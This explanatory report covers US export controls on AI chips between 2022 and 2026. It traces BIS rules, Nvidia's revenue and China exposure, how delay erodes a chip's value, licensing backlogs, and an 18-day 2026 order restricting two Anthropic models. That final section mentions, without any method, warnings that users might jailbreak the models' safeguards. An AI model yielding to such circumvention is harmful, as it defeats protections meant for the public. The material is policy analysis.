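# AI chip export controls and the pace of AI investment: why rules lag the market and how long restrictions last

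## What chip export controls are and what the timing problem is

An export control is a legal restriction on sending specified goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to keep the most powerful of them out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. BIS has revised them repeatedly while sales of the chips have multiplied.

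*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that on Monday 16 November 2026, BIS moved to stop Chinese companies from renting American AI chips in other countries. The next day Nvidia, the largest seller of such chips, announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice the figure of a year earlier. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, and *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that this forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. So Nvidia was thriving without the market that the controls target, while the government was still closing a route by which Chinese firms could use Nvidia's chips.

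### AI chips and the few companies behind them

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. Training adjusts a model's billions of numerical values until its outputs fit a set of examples. Running the model, called inference, applies those values to a new request. Both consist largely of multiplications that can be done in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first sold for video games, do thousands of them at once. For AI work, GPUs also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked to supply data fast enough to keep them busy.

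Nvidia, a Californian company, designs chips that *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) calls the leading building blocks of AI. Its main data-centre chips, from older to newer, are the A100, the H100 and H200, and the Blackwell and Rubin families. The A800, H800 and H20 are weaker versions made for China. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), also of California, sells competing chips such as the MI308 and MI325X. Neither company owns a factory for its chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors, using lithography machines from ASML of the Netherlands, the only company that sells the most advanced kind. Most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The biggest customers are operators of very large data centres, who accounted for somewhat more than half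 of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the autumn of 2026.

This concentration makes control practical. To stop trade in an ordinary component, a government would have to watch thousands of sellers, but for advanced AI chips it needs only a few companies to comply. Nearly all of them are in the United States or in countries allied or friendly to it, and a buyer they refuse cannot easily find an equal product elsewhere. Computing power is also concentrated. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power developers use to build and run the most capable models.

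### How a control works

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List of items defined by technical description. BIS regulations set out which reasons for control and which destinations require an exporter to get a licence, which permits a sale that would otherwise be illegal.

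The technical description for AI chips includes a performance threshold. BIS measures a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, a little above the limit of 4,800 at which a data-centre chip needs a licence. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same, because 624 × 8 is also 4,992. Multiplying by bit length keeps a manufacturer from lowering a chip's TPP by quoting its speed on larger numbers. Since 2023 BIS has also considered performance density, which relates TPP to the area of the chip.

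An exporter whose chip crosses the threshold must apply for a license, and the outcome depends on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial," the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects to refuse, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers regard this as an effective ban. Under case-by-case review, the exporter has a real chance of approval. BIS can therefore loosen a control without changing the threshold. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China.

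Other controls depend on who buys the goods or how they will be used. The Entity List names companies and institutions to which exporters may not send listed goods without a licence, but it covers only those it names. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, the phone business that the Chinese technology company Huawei sold in November 2020. Huawei was on the list, but BIS never added Honor, which resumed its dealings with American suppliers. An end-use control applies wherever the goods go, if the exporter knows that they will be used for a prohibited purpose. The November 2026 rule on data centres contains an end-use control and, as usual with such controls, it is difficult to prove what an exporter knew.

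These controls would accomplish little if they stopped at the American border, because the processors are made in Taiwan. US law reaches foreign-made goods in two ways. It covers foreign products that contain more than a minimal share of American components. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this rule to Huawei in 2020, so that a chip factory anywhere using American tools needed permission to supply the company. In October 2023 BIS did the same to two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a foundry (a contract chip factory) needs a BIS licence before it may send those designers their own chips. A broader version of the rule for advanced computing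 chips appears in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, the worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025. That version's global scope survived the formal repeal of most of the scheme, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Allied governments matter most for chipmaking equipment, because some of the suppliers are Dutch and Japanese companies that American law alone does not fully control. According to the American Action Forum, a policy institute in Washington, the United States has worked with both governments since 2022 to restrict what China can buy. Their rules still differ from the American ones in places, and one proposal before the Senate would force both countries to match the American rules.

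The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not act alone at home either. The Justice Department prosecutes violations, and the State Department helps decide which further countries need licences. The November 2026 rule showed how far the balance between departments can shift. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's press release, attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

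Congress passed the 2018 act and can amend it. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House has approved a bill to bring remote access under the controls. Another bill would forbid licences for certain chips unless Congress approved them. Members also press government departments directly. Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026) describes a letter in which the chairs of two House committees urged the State and Commerce Departments to close gaps in the equipment rules.

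Most of the important chip rules have been interim final rules, which take legal effect before BIS has considered public comments. That saves time, but a rule can still take effect months before companies must comply. According to the legal news service JD Supra, the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. By then the new administration had decided not to enforce it.

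### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a long expansion of the controls that has come "in fits and starts". Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* covers the reversals of 2025, and another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, discusses the clarification that BIS had to issue in May 2026.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips, including the A100 | Becher |
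| October 2023 | BIS widens the chip rules | Becher |
| November 2023 | Licence requirement begins for Chinese-headquartered companies located abroad | Greenberg Traurig |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts HBM and extends its reach over foreign-made equipment | Congressional Research Service |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with compliance due on 15 May | JD Supra |
| April 2025 | US government halts H20 sales to China | Becher |
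| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| May 2025 | BIS requires licences for chip-design software sold to China | Congressional Research Service |
| July 2025 | BIS withdraws the requirement for chip-design software | Congressional Research Service |
| July 2025 | US government tells Nvidia that H20 sales can resume | Becher |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 and MI308 sales, with 15% of proceeds going to the US government | Congressional Research Service |
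| December 2025 | President Trump announces permission for H200 sales to China, with a 25% payment | Congressional Research Service |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS adopts case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips | Congressional Research Service |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS guidance restates the November 2023 requirement | Greenberg Traurig |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule on remote access | Morrison Foerster |
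| 19 November 2026 | The remote-access rule takes effect and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

In June 2026 the Commerce Department also required licences for foreign access to two of the AI developer Anthropic's models, so export control now covers more than hardware. A company can withdraw access to a model overnight, but a chip keeps working for whoever holds it.

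### The claim about timing

The timing problem is the claim that restrictions on AI chips do not last because demand persists regardless of the rules and the rules arrive late. Either premise could be false, and even if both are true, the conclusion might not follow.

The argument about demand would be wrong if buyers lost interest in a chip once it became hard to get, or if their own government steered them to an alternative. Demand also affects sellers, because a company that can sell everything it makes to customers at home has less reason to fight for access to a closed market than one with unsold stock.

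Policy lag is the time between a change in the market and the date a rule responding to it takes practical effect. Both the start and the end are open to dispute. The remote-access rule became law on 19 November 2026, but data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The lag is three months shorter if it is measured to the rule's announcement rather than to that deadline. The start is even harder to date, because markets seldom change on a particular day.

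A late rule can still last for decades, and a prompt one can end early for reasons other than lag. The halt on H20 sales lasted about three months, from April to July 2025, because the government changed its mind after heavy lobbying by Nvidia. The system of controls has also lasted longer than some of its individual restrictions. Several entries in the table cancel earlier ones, but the controls as a whole have outlasted a change of president and now cover more than they did in 2022.

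### Two senses of durability

A restriction can last in law, by staying in force, or in practice, by continuing to limit the computing power its target can use. The AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest example of a restriction that lasted only in law. Most of it remained in the regulations for 22 months, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's repeal notice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that it "has never been enforced".

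An older rule whose status became unclear may have mattered more. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule then revised the same regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new rule, it left unclear how much of the earlier guidance written into that rule still applied, according to Morrison Foerster. A year later, BIS stated in new guidance that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the agency was only clarifying requirements "in place since 2023".

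Legally, nothing had lapsed, but what happened to the chips is less certain. investingLive (2026), relaying Reuters, cites an anonymous person in the chip industry who estimated that hundreds of thousands may have been exported through the opening. It also cites Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, who thought it likely that Chinese companies had been buying Blackwell processors at scale through foreign subsidiaries. Neither is a count, and the true number could be much lower. Still, BIS would have had little need to restate the requirement in 2026 if every exporter had been observing it.

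Partly easing a legal restriction may also fail to bring the expected sales. Since January 2026 American law has provided a way to sell H200 chips to China, but ten months later Nvidia was planning on no data-centre chip revenue from there.

Whether the controls work depends on their purpose, which is unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* raises the questions of what end state the controls are supposed to bring about and how to measure success. A restriction that leaks and eventually expires may have succeeded if the aim is to preserve an American lead during a few decisive years, but it has failed if the aim is to keep China from ever having comparable computing power.

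## Why buyers keep paying for AI chips under restriction

Chinese companies still want AI chips and Nvidia still wants to sell them, but for different reasons. Buyers decide how much to pay based on how much a chip can earn and how soon. Nvidia's interest in a Chinese customer depends on whether it could sell the same chip to someone else, which in 2026 it nearly always could.

### What a year's delay costs

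A buyer can value an AI chip like a lorry or a machine tool, by adding up what it will earn. Its earnings are the rent it brings in, or the rent its owner avoids paying to somebody else, less electricity, cooling and upkeep. Later earnings count for less, because the buyer could have invested the money in the meantime. If a chip earns E in its first year, earnings fall by a share d each year and the discount rate is r, then a chip delivered now and used for n years has the value

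V = E/(1 + r) + E(1 − d)/(1 + r)² + … + E(1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹/(1 + r)ⁿ

The decline, d, comes mainly from competition with newer chips. Nvidia releases new products every year, and *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) lists the next two as Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. A newer chip does more work for the same electricity and floor space, so its owner can undercut the owner of an older one. Because this loss comes with time rather than use, a chip waiting in a warehouse for a licence loses value along with the chips already at work.

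In a hypothetical case, a chip earns $15,000 in its first year, and the figure falls by 30% each calendar year. The buyer uses the chip for four years from delivery, receives each year's earnings at the end of the year and discounts them at 10%.

| Calendar year | Net earnings | Value today if delivered now | Value today if delivered a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,000 | $13,636 | – |
| 2 | $10,500 | $8,678 | $8,678 |
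| 3 | $7,350 | $5,522 | $5,522 |
| 4 | $5,145 | $3,514 | $3,514 |
| 5 | $3,602 | – | $2,236 |
| Total | | $31,350 | $19,950 |

If delivery is late, the buyer loses the most valuable year of use, worth $13,636 today, and gains a fifth year worth only $2,236. The buyer would therefore pay a smuggler, or a foreign firm with chips to rent, up to about $11,400 extra to avoid the wait.

Each year of delay multiplies the chip's value by (1 − d)/(1 + r), which here is 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64. After two years about 40% is left. So a control that only delays delivery by a year still removes more than a third of the chip's value to its buyer. This loss is also why the buyer keeps looking for a way around the control.

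### When old chips become more expensive to rent

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, reported higher rents for every generation of the company's chips on a call with analysts on 17 November 2026, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the call. Kress had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Some customers renewing multi-year leases on Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100 and H200, were paying up to twice the original price. The price of the B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen by more than 60% since its launch.

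By then, Hopper had been on the market for about four years, long enough for the chip in the hypothetical example to lose most of its earning power. But "up to twice" describes only the most expensive renewals, so the average could be well below that. Kress also spoke for a company that benefits when customers believe its products hold their value.

Kress said the reason was that AI had become cheaper to use. Developers pay for a model's output by the token, a fragment of text, and the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May. After a drop that large, use has to grow about 2.5 times to bring total spending back to its old level. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many different models, weekly volume had grown about 3.5 times in three months. One marketplace is a small sample, but growth of that order would explain why customers were renting old chips at higher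 prices.

Suppose rents rise in the invented example, so that the chip's earnings grow by 10% a year from the same $15,000. Each of the four years is then worth $13,636 today, and the chip about $54,500. A chip delivered a year late is worth just as much, because the growth in rent cancels the discount, but only if the buyer still gets four years of use. If the buyer expects to scrap the chip on a fixed date, when newer ones have made it a waste of electricity, late delivery costs the whole first year's $13,636. Rising rents therefore raise what a buyer will pay for a chip, but they may raise or lower what the buyer would pay to avoid waiting.

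### The scale of the spending

Kress told analysts that revenue from the leading AI models was growing fast and put Anthropic's at an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, had $2.5 trillion of orders on hand in November, up from $2 trillion three months earlier, according to 东方财富网. These orders are promises to pay later, and some customers can keep those promises only if their own sales continue to grow.

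Nvidia's sales are a firmer measure because they reflect chips delivered. Operators of the largest data centres bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to secwatch.observer's report on the company's filing. That is an annual rate of about $240 billion, and these operators' total investment is higher because they also pay for buildings, power connections and other companies' chips. Smaller cloud firms, industrial companies and other businesses bought another $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

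### China's place in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose 103% in a year to $115.8 billion, and its net profit for the quarter was $65.3 billion. Very little of the revenue came from China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, puts licensed sales of Hopper chips to China at $2.4 billion, about 2% of the total. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them there.

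Nvidia's $130 billion forecast for the next quarter excludes licensed chip sales to China. Those sales were smaller in the previous quarter than the forecast's margin of error, which is 3%, or $3.9 billion, either way. The forecast covers fourteen weeks instead of the previous quarter's thirteen. Without the extra week it would be roughly $121 billion, and growth on the previous quarter would be about 4% instead of 12%. Nvidia therefore still expects to grow without selling any of these chips to China. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Kress also raised the growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%.

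A year earlier, China had looked much more important to Nvidia. VectorShift, a software company that summarises earnings calls, records that Huang estimated the Chinese market for data-centre chips at about $50 billion a year in November 2025. That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, which would have been 22% of Nvidia's revenue then and would be 11% now. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since risen by $58.8 billion, more than Huang's figure for a full year of Chinese sales. Huang had reason to estimate generously because he wanted access to the market, but the market may have grown since.

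Nvidia could easily forgo this business because it was short of chips to sell. Kress told analysts that all the large cloud operators and neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) Nvidia served were using all their capacity from the company. Kelly (2026) found in *'Now, compute is revenue'* that supply problems were still a concern for Nvidia in August, despite its surging sales. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell the chips it cannot send to China to other waiting customers.

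However, the chips are not quite interchangeable. Worldwide Hopper sales were only about $2 billion in the autumn quarter of 2025, according to VectorShift, less than China alone bought a year later. Customers elsewhere had largely moved on to newer chip families. Nvidia can therefore redirect mainly the resources for making chips, such as factory time and memory, from China to models that other customers prefer. It has a harder time redirecting finished chips that it weakened for the Chinese market, such as the H20, because customers who can buy an H200 have little use for them.

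Nvidia also does not sell to the highest bidder. 东方财富网 reports that it charges customers uniform prices and allocates scarce supply according to whether they have a site ready and the money in place. Companies willing to pay more can instead go to someone who already has chips, and the higher rents on Hopper chips suggest that many are doing so. The profit from unmet demand therefore goes largely to firms that rent out or resell chips, which are the firms that controls on Nvidia's own exports reach least easily.

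The shortage partly supports and partly weakens the claim that demand wears restrictions down. Chinese buyers still have reason to seek out intermediaries. But Nvidia has less to gain from fighting a restriction than it had in 2025, so its pressure on the government should be weaker while the shortage lasts, though it may not disappear. In November 2025, when cloud companies had already sold out of capacity, Huang was still pressing for more exports to China. A manufacturer may worry that customers it cannot serve will settle permanently on a rival's chips, or that lost sales will eventually reduce its research spending.

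### Demand inside China

Nvidia's accounts record only what Chinese companies bought from it legally, so they are a poor guide to what those companies wanted. Chinese firms have applied for 3.4 million chips, and some have looked abroad. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Moonshot's Bid to Rent 8,000+ Nvidia Blackwell GPUs via Europe* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, held talks with European neoclouds about clusters of more than 8,000 Blackwell chips, mainly to run its models and possibly to train them. The talks may not have led to a contract, and they took place before the American rule of 16 November on remote access, but they show that a Chinese developer was willing to look to Europe for chips it could not buy at home. At the invented prices above, a year's delay to 8,000 chips would cost about $91 million, so a developer could justify spending a lot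 to get them abroad sooner.

However, large orders for the H20 failed to appear after the US government approved its sale in August 2025. In Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Kress attributes this to "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China". So Chinese demand for computing power can be strong while demand for a particular American chip collapses. The H20 was a weakened chip that earned a buyer less to offset its price, and buyers had to take both the US and Chinese governments into account. Blackwell chips are far more powerful, and Moonshot rented them in Europe, so it did not have to bring any into China.

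The premium that buyers in China pay for a restricted chip would measure demand there more directly, but it is hard to establish. Illegal sellers do not publish price lists, and a quoted price may cover one chip or a complete server, with or without repairs. The premium also depends on which foreign price it is measured against.

Even a reliable figure for the premium would need careful interpretation. In the invented case, the buyer values a chip today 57% more than the same chip in a year, so avoiding a year's wait could justify a premium of at most about 57%. If buyers in China paid 50% extra, a company with a fixed budget would get a third fewer chips, so the controls would still be restricting it, even though critics could point out that chips were getting through. A falling premium would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that smuggling had become easier or that buyers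 had found an alternative they liked.

### What would weaken demand

Demand for AI chips depends on continued spending by a fairly small number of companies. Kress expected the leading AI developers to account for about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2026. Their actual share of demand is larger because cloud companies also buy chips to rent to them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that investors were already uneasy about AI spending and that Nvidia's shares had fallen by about 17% since the start of the year. Some of the demand also depends on Nvidia helping to finance its customers, a practice that critics call circular. 东方财富网 puts the company's guarantees at $118 billion in total.

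A slump in AI investment would reduce what buyers in China and elsewhere will pay for chips, but it would make Nvidia keener to sell to China. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Its margins imply that the goods it sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion, so the commitments would cover more than three years of sales at the same pace. That is reasonable for a company that expects to grow by 75% in a year. If growth stopped, Nvidia would have far more supply than its customers would buy, and a closed market of $50 billion a year would be well worth lobbying for. Nvidia would therefore probably lobby hardest against the controls when AI investment is falling.

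Shortages of electricity work differently, because a chip without power earns nothing and a buyer whose power connection is a year away has no reason to pay extra for a chip today. Nvidia already takes this into account when it allocates supply, and it plans to concentrate its customer financing on land, power and buildings. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, investors feared that data centre construction would slow. If American sites could not take the chips set aside for them, Nvidia would have more to offer abroad, and foreign customers would matter more to it.

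Good substitutes would do the most to weaken Chinese demand in particular. In the invented case, suppose a Chinese chip does 60% of the American chip's work over the same four years and costs $12,000. It is worth $18,810 to the buyer, $6,810 more than its price. A buyer with room for only one of the two will now pay at most about $24,500 for the American chip, down from $31,350. The Chinese chip can have this effect without matching the American one, because a low price and prompt delivery will make up for much of the missing performance.

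## How long it takes to write, issue and enforce a rule

In the hypothetical case above, a Chinese buyer who waits a year for an AI chip loses more than a third of its value. The buyer gains when the American government is late, because a chip that arrives before a rule takes effect keeps working afterwards. Policy lag builds up in stages. Officials have to notice a gap, draft a rule, settle it with other departments and sometimes with allies, publish it and give companies time to comply. Then BIS has to decide on licence applications and find the exporters who never applied. Some stages take days and others years, and several have no published measurements.

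### From noticing a gap to publishing a rule

Officials can know about a gap in the rules long before they close it. BIS intended its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 to limit China's use of data centres abroad, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The rule that now does so took effect 22 months later. The full delay may be longer, since officials could have noticed the practice well before January 2025.

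Writing the text probably accounts for little of the delay in issuing a rule. BIS promised in May 2025 to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, but did not send a text to the White House office that reviews regulations until 26 February 2026, more than nine months later. It withdrew that text after 15 days, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), whose author could not tell why. BIS then planned to finish by the end of September 2026 and missed that date by seven weeks. Morrison Foerster notes that the administration had not fully worked out the replacement when it announced the end of the old rule.

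Nobody has published a figure for how long departments take to agree on a chip rule, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has described how they work together on licences. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the Defense, Energy and State Departments, which review licence applications with BIS, could not easily see all the relevant papers because BIS kept them in several classified and unclassified systems. Officials told GAO that they sometimes recommended refusing an application just to start a dispute procedure that would give them the full file.

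Talks with allies can take years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded in its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 that American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment still differed, although the United States had been working with the Dutch and Japanese governments since 2022. By April 2026, the BIS office that handled such talks had no staff, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, cited in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Rules on the chips themselves depend less on these talks, because American law already covers chips made abroad.

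Publication is the quickest stage. The remote-access rule became law three days after BIS filed it, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Grace periods vary much more. Most requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule would have applied after four months, and some after a year. One day after publishing that rule, BIS published a rule on checks by chip factories. It applied immediately, with two extra weeks for certain parts. The remote-access rule allows 30 days for some shipments already on their way.

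### Licences and penalties

Once a rule applies, BIS has nine days to complete its initial review of a licence application. Other departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation, and BIS must decide the case or refer it to the president within 90 days of receiving it. Processing took an average of 38 days in 2023, 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came before the administration changed in January 2025, although critics usually compare only the 2023 and 2025 figures.

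Technology companies report much longer waits. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports an early 2026 survey of 31 firms. Of those that answered the question, 56% put their average wait above 180 days and a third put it above 300. The median was 210 days for firms with China as a main export market and 135 days for the others, but the second group had only seven firms. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years. In the council's survey, 56% of companies said that comparable licences had taken one to three months before this administration.

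The official average and the surveys can both be right. The BIS average covers everything the agency licenses, from firearms to supercomputers, but only applications it has processed. An application that sits untouched for two years isn't counted until BIS decides it. CSIS reached its firms through trade associations that want faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to reply.

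Firms can keep exporting chips while BIS drafts a rule, but they must wait while it considers a licence application, so slow licensing restricts exports. Several firms told CSIS that BIS seemed to hold applications for China at the final stage until its leaders had settled their policy. If so, the backlog restricted trade with China without a new rule. It also delayed sales that the government wanted to encourage. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, found that licences for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025.

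Penalties come last and can take the longest. In June 2026 BIS fined the German manufacturer Bosch about $36 million for supplying Huawei in breach of a 2020 rule. BIS found that Bosch's small American compliance team had lacked the expertise to deal with the rule when it appeared, so the company was also slow to respond. Criminal cases against chip smugglers also face delays.

### The AI Diffusion Rule, from January 2025 to November 2026

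BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It divided countries into three tiers. Those in the first were exempt from licensing, those in the second could expect approval, and those in the third, including China, could expect refusal. BIS also added a control on the weights (the numerical values that training produces) of the most advanced AI models. Chip companies and several friendly governments protested.

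On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements would have applied, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS wrote in the website version of the release that it had "announced" the rule's rescission, but in the PDF version that it had "initiated" it. The difference mattered because a federal agency normally has to make a new rule to repeal an old one, and BIS had not started making one.

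Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was itself a rule. GAO decided in May 2026 that it was. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that BIS had told its staff to ignore the regulation for every company, with no end date, and that this changed policy as much as a new regulation would. BIS should therefore have submitted the announcement to Congress, which could have voted it down. GAO also found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force. BIS continued not to enforce it and formally repealed most of it in November 2026, 18 months after the press release.

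In the meantime, a company that wanted to sell chips abroad had to consider a regulation that was still legally in effect, an official promise not to enforce it, and the older requirements it had revised. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the AI Diffusion Rule. The government has five years to bring a case, so a sale in June 2025 could lead to one as late as June 2030, under a different president. Companies further down the supply chain were also at risk, because the regulations prohibit anyone from dealing in goods they know were exported illegally.

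The chance of a penalty for breaking the AI Diffusion Rule was probably small, since a company could cite the press release in its defence. Uncertainty about the older requirements did more damage, because an exporter who thought they had lapsed could sell while a more cautious competitor applied for a licence and waited. Some legal questions remain after the repeal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese customers "significant but contestable".

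### BIS's staff, budget and output

Licence applications per employee at BIS were rising well before 2025. GAO found that BIS's funded posts rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but more than half of the new ones went to an office that deals with foreign technology inside the United States. Export Administration, the unit that writes export rules and handles licences, had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The applications it processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from about 114 per post to 174. BIS had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016.

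Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had left by April 2026, according to Bloomberg's count, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licences. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. Several people also told Bloomberg that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, which earlier heads of the bureau had seldom done.

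BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2023. The loss of staff could explain the drop by itself, but someone familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that companies had also submitted 15% fewer applications than in 2024 and that a government shutdown had stopped work for 43 days. The same person denied that tighter control from the top had caused a backlog.

Rule-making slowed too. BIS's annual report lists nine rules published between 20 January and 30 September 2025. Four updated lists of named companies, one corrected an earlier rule, and none set a new performance threshold for AI chips. In a letter of 29 July 2026, Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained that BIS had published only four updates so far that year, the fewest in 24 years (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). BIS had also added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October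 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023. Warren opposes the administration and was arguing a case, but Miller & Chevalier also describe the bureau as relatively inactive over the period. Counting notices can mislead, however, because a single notice in January 2026 changed the treatment of the H200.

Two weeks earlier, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, had given the House Foreign Affairs Committee a very different account, testifying that BIS was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever". Penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Kessler argued that under President Biden, BIS had approved licences with little scrutiny, even for companies on the Entity List. The annual report lists more than 2,100 such licences, compared with 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. Kessler's account implies that BIS has slowed licensing partly on purpose.

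A few large cases account for much of the increase in penalties. BIS imposed $108 million of civil penalties in 2025, and $95 million of that came from the software company Cadence. Kessler said that civil penalties in 2026 had already reached twice the previous year's total. The $252 million that Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay would alone be enough to reach that level. Indictments are a better guide to routine work, and they rose from 112 to 162. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that the government had cut back on training and outreach for companies while raising the penalties for their mistakes.

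Kessler agreed with the critics that BIS needed more people. Its enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and had more leads than they could follow. The administration asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and the number of enforcement posts from 299 to 669, with 65 officials abroad instead of 25. According to Legis1 (2026), a congressional news service, BIS's total budget would grow by $215 million to $450 million. Export Administration would get only 38 more posts, for engineers and other experts who would mainly support enforcement. The money would therefore help BIS catch violators sooner but do little to help it write rules faster.

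### Letters and orders

BIS can act much faster when it deals with one company. The three-month halt on H20 sales to China in 2025 began with a letter to Nvidia. BIS's annual report lists the restriction among that year's achievements but not among the new rules, because BIS imposed it without making a rule.

An order to Anthropic was issued and lifted even faster. On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, BIS told the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had warned that users might be able to "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality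 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering their defensive work. The Commerce Department let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and it withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how it releases future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department never published the original order, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

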